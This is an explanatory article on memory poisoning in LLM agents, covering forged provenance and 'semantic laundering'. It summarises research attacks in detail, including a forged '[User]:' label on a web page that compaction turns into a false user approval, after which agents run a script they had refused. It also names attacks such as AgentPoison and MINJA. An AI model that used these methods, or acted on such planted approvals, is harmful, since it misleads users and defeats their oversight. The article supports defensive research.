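# Forged and Laundered Provenance in the Memory of AI Agents

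## What does an AI agent remember, and what does it record about each entry's source?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each step and software tools carry it out, for example by searching the web, reading e-mail, changing a file or sending a payment. The model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, and it can work on only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Developers therefore give agents a memory, which is a store of text outside the model. Software copies selected items from it back into the context window when a new task seems to need them. Each stored item is called a memory entry.

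Memory helps an agent with long jobs, but it also lets a single bad input affect the agent long after it arrives. Researchers call the deliberate planting of harmful entries memory poisoning. By the time an agent acts on a planted entry, perhaps weeks later, the web page or e-mail behind it has left the context window. Anyone checking the entry must then rely on its provenance, the record of where the text came from, who wrote it and which earlier text it derives from. An attacker can falsify that record, or leave it alone and count on the agent's own summarising to make a stranger's text read like the agent's own note.

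### Writing, retrieving and acting

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes the life of an entry as a pipeline. The agent writes something to memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. Acting may mean only giving an answer, or it may mean a consequential action, a step with effects outside the conversation such as a payment, a changed setting or data sent out. The same cycle appears as two equations in a test suite for comparing memory systems under attack, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) present in *MemoryDojo*:

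$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$ and $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the full transcript of that session, and $x_t$ is the user's request. $U$ is whatever procedure the system uses to write to memory, and $\rho$ is whatever procedure it uses to search it. The search result $c_t$ goes into the context window with the request. $U$ takes in the whole transcript, which contains the user's words, the agent's words and everything the tools returned. A web page that the agent opened on Monday is therefore an input to the memory it uses on Friday, and the equations do not distinguish the page's text from the user's.

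$U$ seldom copies the session word for word. In most systems, a model consolidates it by rewriting, merging or summarising it into entries. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four triggers for a write: an explicit instruction to remember something, a standing instruction from the developer to save whatever seems relevant, the completion of a task that the agent judges worth keeping as a reusable procedure, and a full context window. An explicit instruction determines the stored text, but in the other three cases a model decides what to write, which leaves an attacker room to influence the result without issuing a command.

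When the context window fills up, a model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces it, a process called compaction. The agent then works from a paraphrase of everything that came before, including the user's instructions. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from the lasting store, because the summary can replace the user's own request within a single session. The two problems overlap in the agents that Dash and colleagues studied, where compaction also writes to the lasting store. They note that compaction prompts typically do not require the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources.

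### One entry, field by field

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers, one of which is a timber merchant called Norvale (both firms are invented). On 3 March the agent is looking up delivery dates and opens a web page, which also states that Norvale has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent saves a note. On 28 March an employee asks it to pay the month's invoices, the software retrieves the note, and the agent has to choose an account. A careful memory system would hold the note in roughly this form:

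| Field | Value in the supplier entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Norvale Timber has a new bank account, ending 4471 |
| Origin label | Untrusted outside content |
| Writer | The payments agent |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 |
| Parent entries | Entry 118, the saved copy of the web page |
| Signature | A code that the memory service computes from the other fields with its secret key |

The agent wrote the sentence, but the information came from the page, so the entry's writer and origin are different, though easy to confuse. The parent link is the first step of the entry's lineage, the chain of earlier entries and sources behind it. The signature lets software detect if somebody later alters a field.

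Louck describes a similar entry, with content, origin, scope, time of writing and a field for what the entry may authorize. The origin label has one of four values: user, trusted tool, agent, or untrusted external content. Many deployed agents record much less. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from, so the table shows what a defender would like to have, and an investigator may well find only the first row.

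Whether an entry's content is true, whether its recorded source is correct, and what it may justify are separate questions, though people tend to answer them together. If Norvale really has changed banks and the page is its own, the content is true and the label is correct, but the entry still should not justify a payment, since anyone can publish a page. If an employee mistypes an account number in a message to the agent, the entry is false, but its label ("user") is correct, and most designs would let it justify a payment. If somebody changes the label on the web note to "user", the provenance is false even if the account number is right.

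Authority, in this sense, is what an entry may justify, and it comes in degrees. Louck uses three: nothing, informing an answer, and licensing an action. The agent may mention even an entry of the lowest grade in an answer, as long as it also gives the source. If an employee asks about Norvale, the agent can reasonably say that a web page listed a new account, but that entry doesn't justify paying into the account.

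Someone would have to telephone Norvale to check whether the content is true. Recording the source is easier, because a system can do it without judging the text. The ordinary software around the model controls the routes by which text reaches the agent. An employee's message comes in through a logged-in session, and the web page comes back from a call to the browsing tool. The software that made the call can label the returned text according to the tool it called, regardless of what the text says, before the model sees any of it. A web page written to look like a message from the finance director still gets the label for web pages.

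A language model cannot reliably label the sources of its own input. Dash and colleagues point out that a model receives all its input as one flat sequence, with no structural boundary between instructions and data, and that it often cannot tell which source a passage came from once several share the context window. Code therefore has to label the content as it comes in.

Louck states the idea as a formal assumption: a monitor assigns each write its true origin from the channel, never from the content, and the channel itself is authenticated, for instance by signed tool responses. All of Louck's guarantees depend on this assumption. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will label the tool's output as trusted. The labels also depend on how finely the system divides its channels. An authenticated connection to the firm's mail server establishes which server delivered a message,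 but not that Norvale sent it. A system that labelled the whole mailbox "trusted tool" would have given every stranger's e-mail the same label.

### What the attacker controls

Most of this research assumes an attacker who controls a page, file, e-mail or tool output that the agent will read, but not the host (the machine and software that run the agent), the signing keys or the user's messages. Dash and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot see the memory store or the agent's reasoning and does not know which model is running. Yang and colleagues allow the attacker only one action, an addition to a single tool result.

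In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) study an attacker who can only send e-mail to the victim's inbox. In their example, which is close to the supplier case, a message claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the mail goes to the attacker. They tested an attack they designed themselves on five agent designs and four models, and report that about 98% of their planted messages got into memory and about 60% later took effect. They also distinguish outsiders from people with a working relationship to the firm, such as contractors and vendors, who know names and projects and can write a more convincing message. In the supplier case, knowing that the furniture maker buys from Norvale would give an attacker the same kind of advantage.

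The attack on the payments agent works only if the agent writes an entry, the entry keeps the new account number through any rewriting, and the search on 28 March returns the entry. Louck's attacker also cannot forge an origin label. That is a reasonable assumption when asking how much a correct label helps, but attacks on the record itself break it.

### Earlier attacks, and what memory design changes

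The first attack in this line was AgentPoison. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) placed a few records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base and tuned a trigger phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve those records. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the need for direct access with MINJA, described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In this attack, an ordinary user asks questions worded so that the agent itself writes harmful records into a memory bank that other users share. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) then used a documentation file to plant invented success stories, relying on the agent's tendency to imitate whatever its memory lists as having worked before.

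None of these exactly matches the attacker in the supplier case. AgentPoison needs write access to the store, MINJA needs an account on a shared system, and the tested version of MemoryGraft needs an agent that runs code it finds in documentation. The headline figures also measure different things. Dong and colleagues report that 98.2% of their attempts got harmful records into memory and that 76.8% of attacks then succeeded. In Srivastava and He's test, 10 of the 110 records were planted, and these accounted for 23 of the agent's 48 retrievals over twelve ordinary queries. That figure does not measure how often the agent took harmful actions.

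Early tests also tended to start from a nearly empty memory, which makes attacks look more effective. When Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical-records agent using GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of runs with an empty store. With six legitimate records already present, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded in 6.67%. They tried only one pair of patients, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other cases, though existing records would probably still lower the success rate. Yang and colleagues loaded about fifty harmless conversations into each of five memory systems before the attack, and planted text then affected fewer later tasks in all five. In Memora, it affected only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs contained at least one affected task, which is the more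 relevant figure for an attacker who needs only one misdirected payment.

How an agent writes and retrieves memories affects these attacks a good deal, and the systematic study by Dash and colleagues gives the clearest comparison. They built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and ran it on two publicly available agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both with the same model and default settings. The planted instruction reached the memory store in 34.25% of cases on average on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. When it did reach the store, it influenced a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES.

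Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES saves more freely, with a permissive retention policy and a compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, which an attacker can reach by padding the text. It also loads its memory into every new session automatically, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent calls a search tool. The difference is clearest for the class of attack most like the Norvale page, a plausible statement of fact with no command in it. OpenClaw saved 8.33% of such statements to memory, and HERMES saved 64.50%. The explanation is plausible, but comparing two whole agents cannot show how much each choice contributes. The study also used only one model, and for e-mail, chat and web pages it gave the agent a labelled block of text with a warning that the data was untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched the material through a tool.

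Yang and colleagues instead kept the agent fixed and varied its memory system. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, some trace of the planted text reached the store in more than 97% of runs on four of the five systems. The systems differed in how often they retrieved that text. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, returned planted text in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 21.02%. Graphiti also stores the full text, but its search returns short facts about relations between things, and the corresponding figures were 33.43% and 7.76%.

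There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Dash and colleagues cite "Manipulating AI memory for profit", a report Microsoft (2026) published in February. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant lasting recommendations. The companies were real businesses in fields including finance, health and legal services. They usually put the prompt behind a website button that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made software for building such buttons was freely available.

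These are counts of attempts. Microsoft gives no success rate, but reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The usual attacker model also rules out this route, because the planted text arrives as the user's own message. A label based on the channel would be "user", which is accurate only in that the user's browser submitted the text. To distinguish text pre-filled by a link from text the user typed, a system would have to treat the pre-filled text as a separate channel with less authority.

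## How do false content, forged provenance and laundering differ?

The furniture maker's agent will misdirect a payment if it acts on an entry with the wrong account number. An attacker can cause this by planting a false claim, falsifying the record of the claim's source, or relying on a step inside the system to give the claim more authority than it deserves.

### Three attacks on the supplier entry

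In content forgery, an attacker plants a false statement, but the system records its provenance correctly. For example, the attacker publishes a page with their own account number, the agent saves the number, and the memory service labels the entry "untrusted outside content". The statement doesn't have to contain a command, so a filter that looks for injected instructions may miss it.

Provenance forgery means falsifying the fields, role labels or links that record where an entry came from. An attacker with write access to the store can change a note's label from "untrusted outside content" to "user". Without that access, an attacker can make part of a web page look like a message from an employee, which the software or the model may mistake for a real one. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) covers a variant in which planted text imitates the agent's own reasoning log.

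The effect of forged provenance depends on whether the attacker can alter the authoritative record or only the text the agent reads. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports a test of both, using false warnings meant to make an agent abandon a legitimate task. When the attacker forged source tags inside the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash abandoned 0%, 20% and 7% of tasks, much the same as with truthful tags (0%, 27% and 0%). The agents could resist the forged tags because they could check the warning against authoritative metadata, as they did in the logs. When the attacker altered the authoritative record, the models abandoned 100%, 93% and 93% of tasks. Stopping was then the right response, because the record did show a different approval state.

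Laundering is any process that gives untrusted content more authority than its origin warrants. Suppose that on 15 March the agent tidies its notes, and a model merges the Norvale note with others into the line "Norvale Timber: pay invoices to account ending 4471". The memory service stores the line as a new entry with a correct link to the note of 3 March, and labels it "agent" because the service labels text by whoever composed it. A stranger's claim now reads like a payment instruction. This is semantic laundering, in which the wording or status of a claim changes while the entry's fields, links and signatures stay valid.

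| Attack on the supplier entry | Is the claim true? | Is the origin label correct? | Does the signature verify? | Which check could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content forgery: the page gives the attacker's account | No | Yes | Yes | A telephone call to Norvale, or a comparison with independent bank records |
| Provenance forgery after signing: somebody changes the stored label to "user" | Either | No | No | The signature check |
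| Provenance forgery before signing: page text passes for an employee's message, and the service signs the result | Either | No | Yes | A comparison with the messages the employee actually sent |
| Semantic laundering: a summary turns the page's claim into a payment instruction | Either | Yes under the system's rule, though "agent" hides the number's source | Yes | A comparison with the original page, reached through the parent links |

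The signature check detects only one of the four, because a signature protects whatever the service recorded, right or wrong. In *MemLineage* (2026), a defence that signs memory entries, the record includes the writer, a trust level, links to parent entries and a hash of the source data (a short fingerprint computed from it). The check would detect a later change to any of these, but not an error that was already there when the service signed.

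The categories overlap. A successful provenance forgery gives untrusted text too much authority, so it is also laundering in the broad sense, and a laundered claim is often false. The division is still useful because the attacks require different checks.

### The formal definition of semantic laundering

The term comes from Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, a position paper with no measurements. They borrow the idea of warrant from the philosophy of knowledge, where it means whatever makes a true belief count as knowledge and not a lucky guess. In their version, the warrant for a claim $P$ has two parts:

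$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$

$O$ is the set of observations that ground the claim, and $I$ is the set of inference rules that lead from them to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds an observation or a validated rule, meaning one that somebody has independently shown to be correct, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Making the reasoning from the same observations more fluent or persuasive does not strengthen the warrant.

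An architecture exhibits semantic laundering at a boundary $B$, which may be a tool call, an interface or a model, if it meets four conditions:

1. A claim $P_1$ has weak warrant.
2. $P_1$ passes through $B$ and comes out as $P_2$.
3. $P_2$ has strong warrant.
4. No step between $P_1$ and $P_2$ added an observation or a validated rule.

The last two conditions contradict each other if read literally, because a claim cannot gain warrant when nothing has been added to it. The definition makes sense if "strong warrant" in the third condition means the status the system assigns to $P_2$. Romanchuk and Bondar's informal description supports this reading, since it refers to a claim the system accepts as an observation.

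Suppose the payments agent has a tool called "fraud expert", which is a second language model with a suitable prompt. The agent sends it the Norvale note, and the tool replies that the change of account looks legitimate. The agent's software records this opinion as a tool result, just as it would record the result of a database query. The claim now has a higher status, but there is no new evidence for it, because the second model, however capable, had only the note to go on.

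Suppose the tool instead queries a bank service, which returns Norvale Timber as the account's registered holder. This is a new observation about who owns the account, so the fourth condition fails and the definition correctly classifies this as verification. Romanchuk and Bondar make this distinction by sorting tools into three classes: observers, such as sensors and database queries; computations, such as sorting and filtering; and generators, such as language models. Only observers and computations may supply observations.

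The class of the tool doesn't settle every case, however. If a clerk had copied the new account number from the same web page into the firm's supplier register, a query to that register would count as an observer. The query would accurately return the register's contents, but they wouldn't be independent evidence about Norvale's bank account. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address this with a defence in which a "trusted tool" label covers only the authenticated envelope, meaning which tool returned the text. The text itself inherits the lowest trust level of any data the tool read.

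The fourth condition is also all-or-nothing. If the attacker puts the same account number on a second web page, an agent that reads it has technically made a new observation. Treating the number as confirmed would then not count as laundering under the formal definition, even though one person could have written both pages. The broader definition covers this case because it compares the authority an entry ends up with to the authority its origins justify.

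The definition also implies, more debatably, that no language model can ever add warrant, however accurate it is. Suppose a model compares the note with Norvale's contract and correctly reports that both contain the same account number. This report adds no warrant, because both documents were already available and a model's output is not a validated rule. One could object that a checker with a known, low error rate provides some evidence, as a medical test does. Romanchuk and Bondar reject this on principle, since they hold that a claim's status depends only on its connection to observations and admissible rules. Their position makes most sense for payments and other consequential actions, where an attacker may choose inputs that the model gets wrong.

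The apparent disagreement between Romanchuk and Bondar and Louck about channels is mostly a difference in wording. Romanchuk and Bondar write that warrant must come from content and not from the channel, by which they mean the bare fact that some text arrived through a tool call. Their sample code sets a claim's strength according to the class of the tool and whether the result has been confirmed. Louck's rule is that origin labels come from the channel, meaning an authenticated source. In both proposals, a claim's authority does not depend on its wording.

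### Hard cases

If Norvale really has changed banks and somebody relabels the web note "user", the note's content is true but its provenance is forged. The entry would pass a fact-check, because Norvale would confirm the account number by telephone, even though nobody at the furniture maker approved the change.

Even without any forgery, a claim can also be true and still not authorize an action. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built a benchmark from pairs of histories that contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one history the user states the claim, and in the other it comes only from a source that cannot authorize the action, so the agent should act only in the first. Even a trusted source may be the wrong kind. They note that a calendar tool can establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it. Similarly,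 according to *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a correctly cited sentence may still be inadmissible as evidence of consent.

In a second case, Norvale has its own login to the furniture maker's supplier portal, and a dishonest Norvale employee uses it to enter a false account number. The entry's label and signature are correct, so this is content forgery, and provenance checks can't detect it. *MutMem* (2026), which describes a system for signing changes to memory, lists retention, authorization, integrity and truth as separate properties and claims cryptographic support only for the first three. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) also warns that a memory with an internal, trusted label may be wrong. If the portal counted as a trusted tool, Louck's rules could allow the payment based on its entry alone.

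If a thief had stolen Norvale's password instead, the classification would depend on what the label names, because "Norvale's portal account" would be correct but "Norvale" would be false. A similar problem can arise over time without anybody lying. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic and traceable after somebody has cancelled the booking.

An entry that tells the agent which sources to trust is harder to classify. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents like OpenClaw, which reload a set of memory files at the start of each session. The attacker controls only outside content, such as e-mails, forum posts and marketplace listings. In the paper's "provenance corruption" attacks, this content leads the agent to record the attacker's preferred source as the one to consult. When later asked for information, the agent gives an answer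 that looks responsive but comes from the wrong source.

Ma and colleagues tested two versions on an undefended OpenClaw agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 15 trials in each of two settings. A post on a developer forum redirected the agent to the attacker's source in all 30 trials. A seller's marketplace listing succeeded in 67% of trials in one setting and 53% in the other. The researchers designed these attacks themselves and also propose a defence against them.

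For the furniture maker, the equivalent would be an entry naming a website as Norvale's official page for payment notices. If the system labels that entry "untrusted outside content", the label is correct but the claim is false, so the first step is content forgery. Laundering follows when the agent reads a new account number on that site and treats it as official. The label on the new number may also be correct, since the number came from that site. "Provenance corruption" is therefore an attack on the agent's later choice of sources and doesn't falsify the record of where any entry came from.

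OpenClaw's files had no authority labels to falsify, and text seems to gain some authority just by being stored in memory. Ma and colleagues stored a harmless writing convention, which was to include a short review of risks in each document. The agent included a review in 14 of 30 tasks, compared with none when the convention was absent. The number fell to 4 when memory also contained a policy against unrequested additions, and to none when the user gave a contrary instruction. The convention was still in memory in both of these cases, so an agent can keep text in memory without obeying it.

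The last case combines provenance forgery with laundering. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined coding agents whose software turns the whole conversation into one plain string before a model summarizes it. A text marker shows where each speaker's turn begins, and the software doesn't neutralize copies of that marker inside files or web pages. An attacker can therefore write a passage that looks like a user turn, and the summarizer copies it into the list of the user's instructions.

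The forgery happens in the web page, and the summary then launders the result by removing what remained of the original context. The summary is accurate to the plain string, so comparing the two would reveal no discrepancy, but comparing the summary with the separate messages that the software held before joining them could reveal one. If the memory service signs the summary, it signs a false attribution, as in the table's third row.

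Dabirsiaghi also distinguishes survival from laundering. A planted line survives if it appears anywhere in the summary. It is laundered only if it appears in a part presented as coming from the user, with nothing to indicate another source. In agents that kept each message's role in a separate field, planted commands often survived but were attributed to a document. Preventing laundering therefore doesn't require deleting all untrusted text.

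### How other authors use the terms

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, distinguishes provenance loss from safety attribute laundering, two things that many papers conflate. Provenance loss removes information about a claim's source, contributor or derivation. Safety attribute laundering occurs when the claim then appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. If the Norvale note loses its label and the system treats its origin as unknown, the note has lost provenance but gained no authority. The note is laundered if the system instead mistakes it for company policy.

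The survey also covers cases in which text gains authority even though its source is known. For instance, the software around a model may carry a tool's text unchanged into a later call and present it there as a message from the user. Chen, Feng and colleagues count this as laundering too. Keeping a record of the source is therefore not enough if the software assigns the text the wrong role when it assembles the next prompt.

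Other authors draw the boundary differently. Louck defines laundering as a transformation that erases content's untrusted origin but preserves its effect on behaviour, and assumes that the attacker cannot forge labels. Xu and colleagues' typical case is a summary that makes advice from a web page look like a habit of the user, and they also assume that the attacker can't write trusted metadata. Dabirsiaghi's main attack, by contrast, depends on a forged role marker. Rates of "laundering" from these papers therefore measure different things. Zhan and colleagues reserve "authority laundering" for deliberate attacks, and call the underlying failure "authority collapse" whether or not anyone exploits it.

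*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) uses "laundering" for a loss of caution as well as a loss of source. In one of Kwon's tests, the memory product mem0 turned a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into the flat statement that Alice had administrator clearance. Kwon then varied the source and the wording separately across five models. Naming a user as the source of a confident claim made little difference to the number of improper access grants, except on Claude Haiku 4.5, but hedged wording usually cut that number sharply. An entry that drops a "probably" can therefore mislead the agent even if its source is correct.

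*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes laundering that involves no attacker. In its example, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from one vendor, and later restricts the permission to lunches. An accounting record, which cannot grant permissions, then lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The agent's memory records that category as part of the permission, so a later order for refreshments appears to have approval.

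This fits the broad definition of laundering, since a record without authority has widened a permission. Checking only that the permission came from the manager would not catch the problem, because the permission did come from the manager. But Cerruti and colleagues also include cases where memory fails to store a revocation and an old permission stays in force. In those cases, no untrusted content has gained authority. The permission was genuine when the manager gave it, and the error is treating it as current.

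## How can an attacker forge the record of who said something?

An agent's software usually keeps each part of a conversation as a separate message with a role field, which names the source as user, assistant or tool. The field is outside the text, so nothing on a web page can change it. But an in-band label is part of the text, like a character's name in a script, so anyone who can add text can also add a label that attributes it to someone else.

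*SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks that plant instructions in a model's input, classifies this kind of forgery as "structural spoofing". The category covers fake role labels, invented user messages and counterfeit tool results, all of which misrepresent where the text came from.

Dabirsiaghi traced one such forgery from a web page, through compaction, to a command the agent ran. Dabirsiaghi, who works for a security company, designed the attack and proposes a defence against it.

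### How a planted line becomes a user's instruction

In the recorded session that Dabirsiaghi describes in most detail, a developer asks a coding agent called pi to find out why some tests fail. The project's own documentation points to a setup guide on a website that the attacker controls. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The agent fetches the guide, which contains one planted line. The line starts with the label that pi's software uses for user messages, the word "User" in square brackets and a colon, and states that the user has already approved a certain installation script. The software still holds the guide as a tool result. The agent reads the script, finds several risks and declines to run it.
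2. The developer triggers compaction. The software joins the messages into one labelled string and drops the role fields, and the planted label stays as it was.
3. A model receives the string and summarizes it under fixed headings, one of which is for the user's constraints and preferences. The planted line has the same form as a real user message, so the model lists the approval there.
4. The summary replaces the conversation, including the tool result that showed where the line came from. The developer asks what is next, and two seconds later the agent runs the script.

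The summary kept the agent's findings about the script, including that it downloads a program over an unencrypted connection, but added that the user had approved the script. In a parallel session, Dabirsiaghi served the same guide without the planted line and sent the same messages. The summary from that session contained an instruction not to run the script until somebody had verified it, and the agent asked for approval.

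A very capable summarizing model might detect that the "message" is in the middle of a setup guide, but without the role fields it can only guess the speaker from such clues.

### Comparing nine agents, with and without the label

Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged approval in nine publicly released coding agents and ran each agent's own compaction prompt and code for preparing the conversation. For each agent, three models from leading laboratories wrote five summaries each, giving 15 runs. Another model then judged whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's standing instruction. A second judge, from a different model family, rechecked 18 of the summaries and agreed with the first on all of them.

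Five of the agents flatten the conversation into a string. Of these, pi, opencode and Aider laundered the forged approval in all 15 of their runs, OpenHands in 14 and Cline in 13. The other four agents, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue, are role-typed, so they pass messages to the summarizer with the role fields intact. No laundered approval appeared in their 60 runs, or in any run without the planted line. With only 15 runs per agent, the true rate for a single role-typed agent could still be as high as about 20%, but the difference between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

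But the agents also differ in their prompts, so this comparison alone cannot show that the label is responsible. A second experiment tested this by planting the same words with and without the forged label. With pi's prompt and models from Anthropic and OpenAI, laundering rose from 6% without the label to 87% with it. Dabirsiaghi repeated the test with three versions of Gemini CLI's prompt and a flattened conversation format that Gemini CLI doesn't actually use. The label raised the laundering rates from 28% to 79%, 3% to 69%, and 0% to 74%.

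Another experiment in the paper gives a lower rate for pi, 67 to 69%. The paper cites the same raw runs for both results, and the lower figure is probably an average over labelled and unlabelled text. If seven in nine of the planted texts carried the label, the average for pi would be 69%, and the same mixture also reproduces the averages for all three versions of the Gemini CLI prompt. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so this is a reconstruction from its figures. If it is right, 87% is the better estimate of the forged label's effect, and the 67 to 69% result mainly shows that the rate barely depends on which laboratory built the summarizing model.

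Telling the summarizer to beware of planted instructions reduces laundering but doesn't stop it. When Dabirsiaghi added Gemini CLI's version of this rule to the prompt for flattened conversations, laundering fell from 53% to 46% on Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% on OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% on Zhipu's. Repeated compaction doesn't remove laundered approvals either. In pi, the share of runs with one stayed at 67% over five successive compactions.

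### From a false memory to an action

A forged approval in the summary does harm only if the agent relies on it. In one test, the planted text was an instruction to leave a certain directory alone, and the task then required changing a file there. A fresh agent working from the laundered summary planned to avoid the file in 92% of runs, compared with 98% when the user had really given the instruction and 6% when nobody had. Dabirsiaghi points out that an attacker could use this to keep a reviewing agent away from a file with a hidden flaw. The test measured only stated plans, and some runs used flattened versions of role-typed agents.

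In the execution tests, the agent could run commands in an isolated container, and the attacker's script only created a file to show that it had run. The table shows results for pi with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with five runs per cell. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Length of the conversation, in tokens | Forged approval reached the summary | Agent ran the script | Agent ran the script after a genuine approval |
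|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| About 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| About 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Not tested |
| About 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The forged approval reached memory at every length. In a separate series with three runs per length, it did so up to about 908,000 tokens, close to the model's limit. The agent never ran the script without an approval. With one, it ran the script less often as the conversation grew, and the drop was the same whether the approval was forged or real. The agent therefore seems to have become more cautious about the script in general in longer sessions, rather than to have detected the forgery. Five runs per condition are too few to establish that the two rates are equal, but they do rule out that agents reliably detect a laundered approval.

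Dabirsiaghi argues that a longer conversation forces the summarizer to compress more, so the planted approval becomes a minor line among many. As the conversation grew, a model's rating of the approval's prominence in the summary fell from 5.0 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In conversations of about 260,000 tokens, putting the approval at the end, where summaries preserve more detail, raised execution to 4 of 5. Repeating it four times lowered execution to 0 of 5, apparently because the summarizer treated the copies as boilerplate. The ratings are weak evidence for Dabirsiaghi's explanation because the same model wrote the summaries, rated them and acted on them.

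The other four flattening agents ran the script too, OpenHands in 4 of 5 runs and opencode, Cline and Aider in 1 of 5 each. For these tests, Dabirsiaghi made sure the approval reached the summary to measure the last step separately.

These experiments were all staged, though they used real prompts, models and code for flattening the conversation. Dabirsiaghi handed the finished summary to a generic agent with a fixed message telling it to go ahead. That agent had not read or assessed the attacker's page. It also had no approval dialogue or network restriction, whereas Codex, for instance, blocks network access by default and would have stopped the download.

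A live test removed most of this staging. A scripted user typed into the real pi program, the agent fetched the page over a network, and compaction ran inside the program. In 3 of 6 sessions with the planted line, the agent refused to run the script before compaction and ran it afterwards, which is where the paper's figure of about 50% comes from. This happened in none of the 5 sessions counted without the line. Dabirsiaghi excluded a sixth session without the line because the agent ran the script in its first turn, before any compaction.

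The live test is good evidence that the whole chain can happen in a released product, but poor evidence of how often it would. If the planted line made no difference, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all three executions fell among the six attacked sessions. The sessions were also short, and Dabirsiaghi had to change a setting to make compaction summarize them. Results also varied with the user's next message. A bare "ok" led to no executions in three sessions, while a mildly urgent message led to some even without the planted line. The 50% rate comes from sessions where the user wrote "ok, what's next?", the wording that most clearly separated sessions with the planted line from those without it.

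The paper also describes the three successes inconsistently. It states in one place that every summary listed the user's approval among the constraints, and in another that one summary contained no explicit attribution to the user. If the second statement is right, only two of the three executions resulted from laundering in the strict sense.

In about half of the attacked live sessions, the agent's earlier refusal survived compaction and stopped the attack. Dabirsiaghi therefore wrote transcripts in which the agent thoroughly inspects the script and rejects it, then tried to outweigh the rejection with further forgeries, including invented notes by the agent and a fake tool result showing that the script was safe. The summarizer still attributed the forged approval to the user in 27 of 30 runs, but the agent ran the script only once in 40 runs with any kind of forgery. The summarizer could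 compare a forged claim about the agent's own checks with the real tool results in the same transcript, and it often noted that they disagreed. It could not check a forged approval this way, because a user may approve something at any time without giving a reason.

Models also judge the action itself. In live testing, a script that would have stolen passwords never ran, even after the approval had been laundered. In one session the agent mentioned the earlier approval as fact and still refused. The furniture maker's agent would have less reason to refuse, since a payment to a supplier is an ordinary request and a new account number doesn't look dangerous.

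### Escaping the labels or keeping the roles

One repair is to escape the labels, which means that before joining the messages, the software changes every copy of its own label inside untrusted text, for instance by putting an extra character in front of it. Only labels the software wrote itself then have the exact form that marks a speaker. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce laundering to the rate for unlabelled text, which was 6% with pi's prompt. Some untrusted text would still gain authority, because a summarizer can misattribute a claim that carries no label.

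Escaping stops a forged role label only if it alters the characters that make up the label. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examined Handlebars, a common tool for filling text into templates, which by default escapes characters that have a special meaning on web pages. This disables role labels built from angle brackets but leaves those made with colons, square brackets or Markdown headings intact. On GPT-4o mini, it reduced the success of one angle-bracket forgery from 56% to 12%, while a forgery with a plain name and colon succeeded every time with or without escaping. The models tested were mostly older and small, and the newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, resisted every attempt. However, the same characters survive escaping regardless of the model. Since pi's label consists of a word, square brackets and a colon, ordinary web escaping would leave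 it fully usable for an attacker.

The other repair is to keep the messages role-typed all the way to the summarizer, as Codex and three others already do. This removes the string in which pi's label had meaning, but it moves the problem to the model. The service that runs the model must still convert the typed messages into a single sequence, and it marks the boundaries with special tokens that ordinary text can never produce. If a web page contains the same characters, the model receives them as ordinary text tokens. The input therefore always contains the true boundaries, but the model has to rely on them and ignore imitations.

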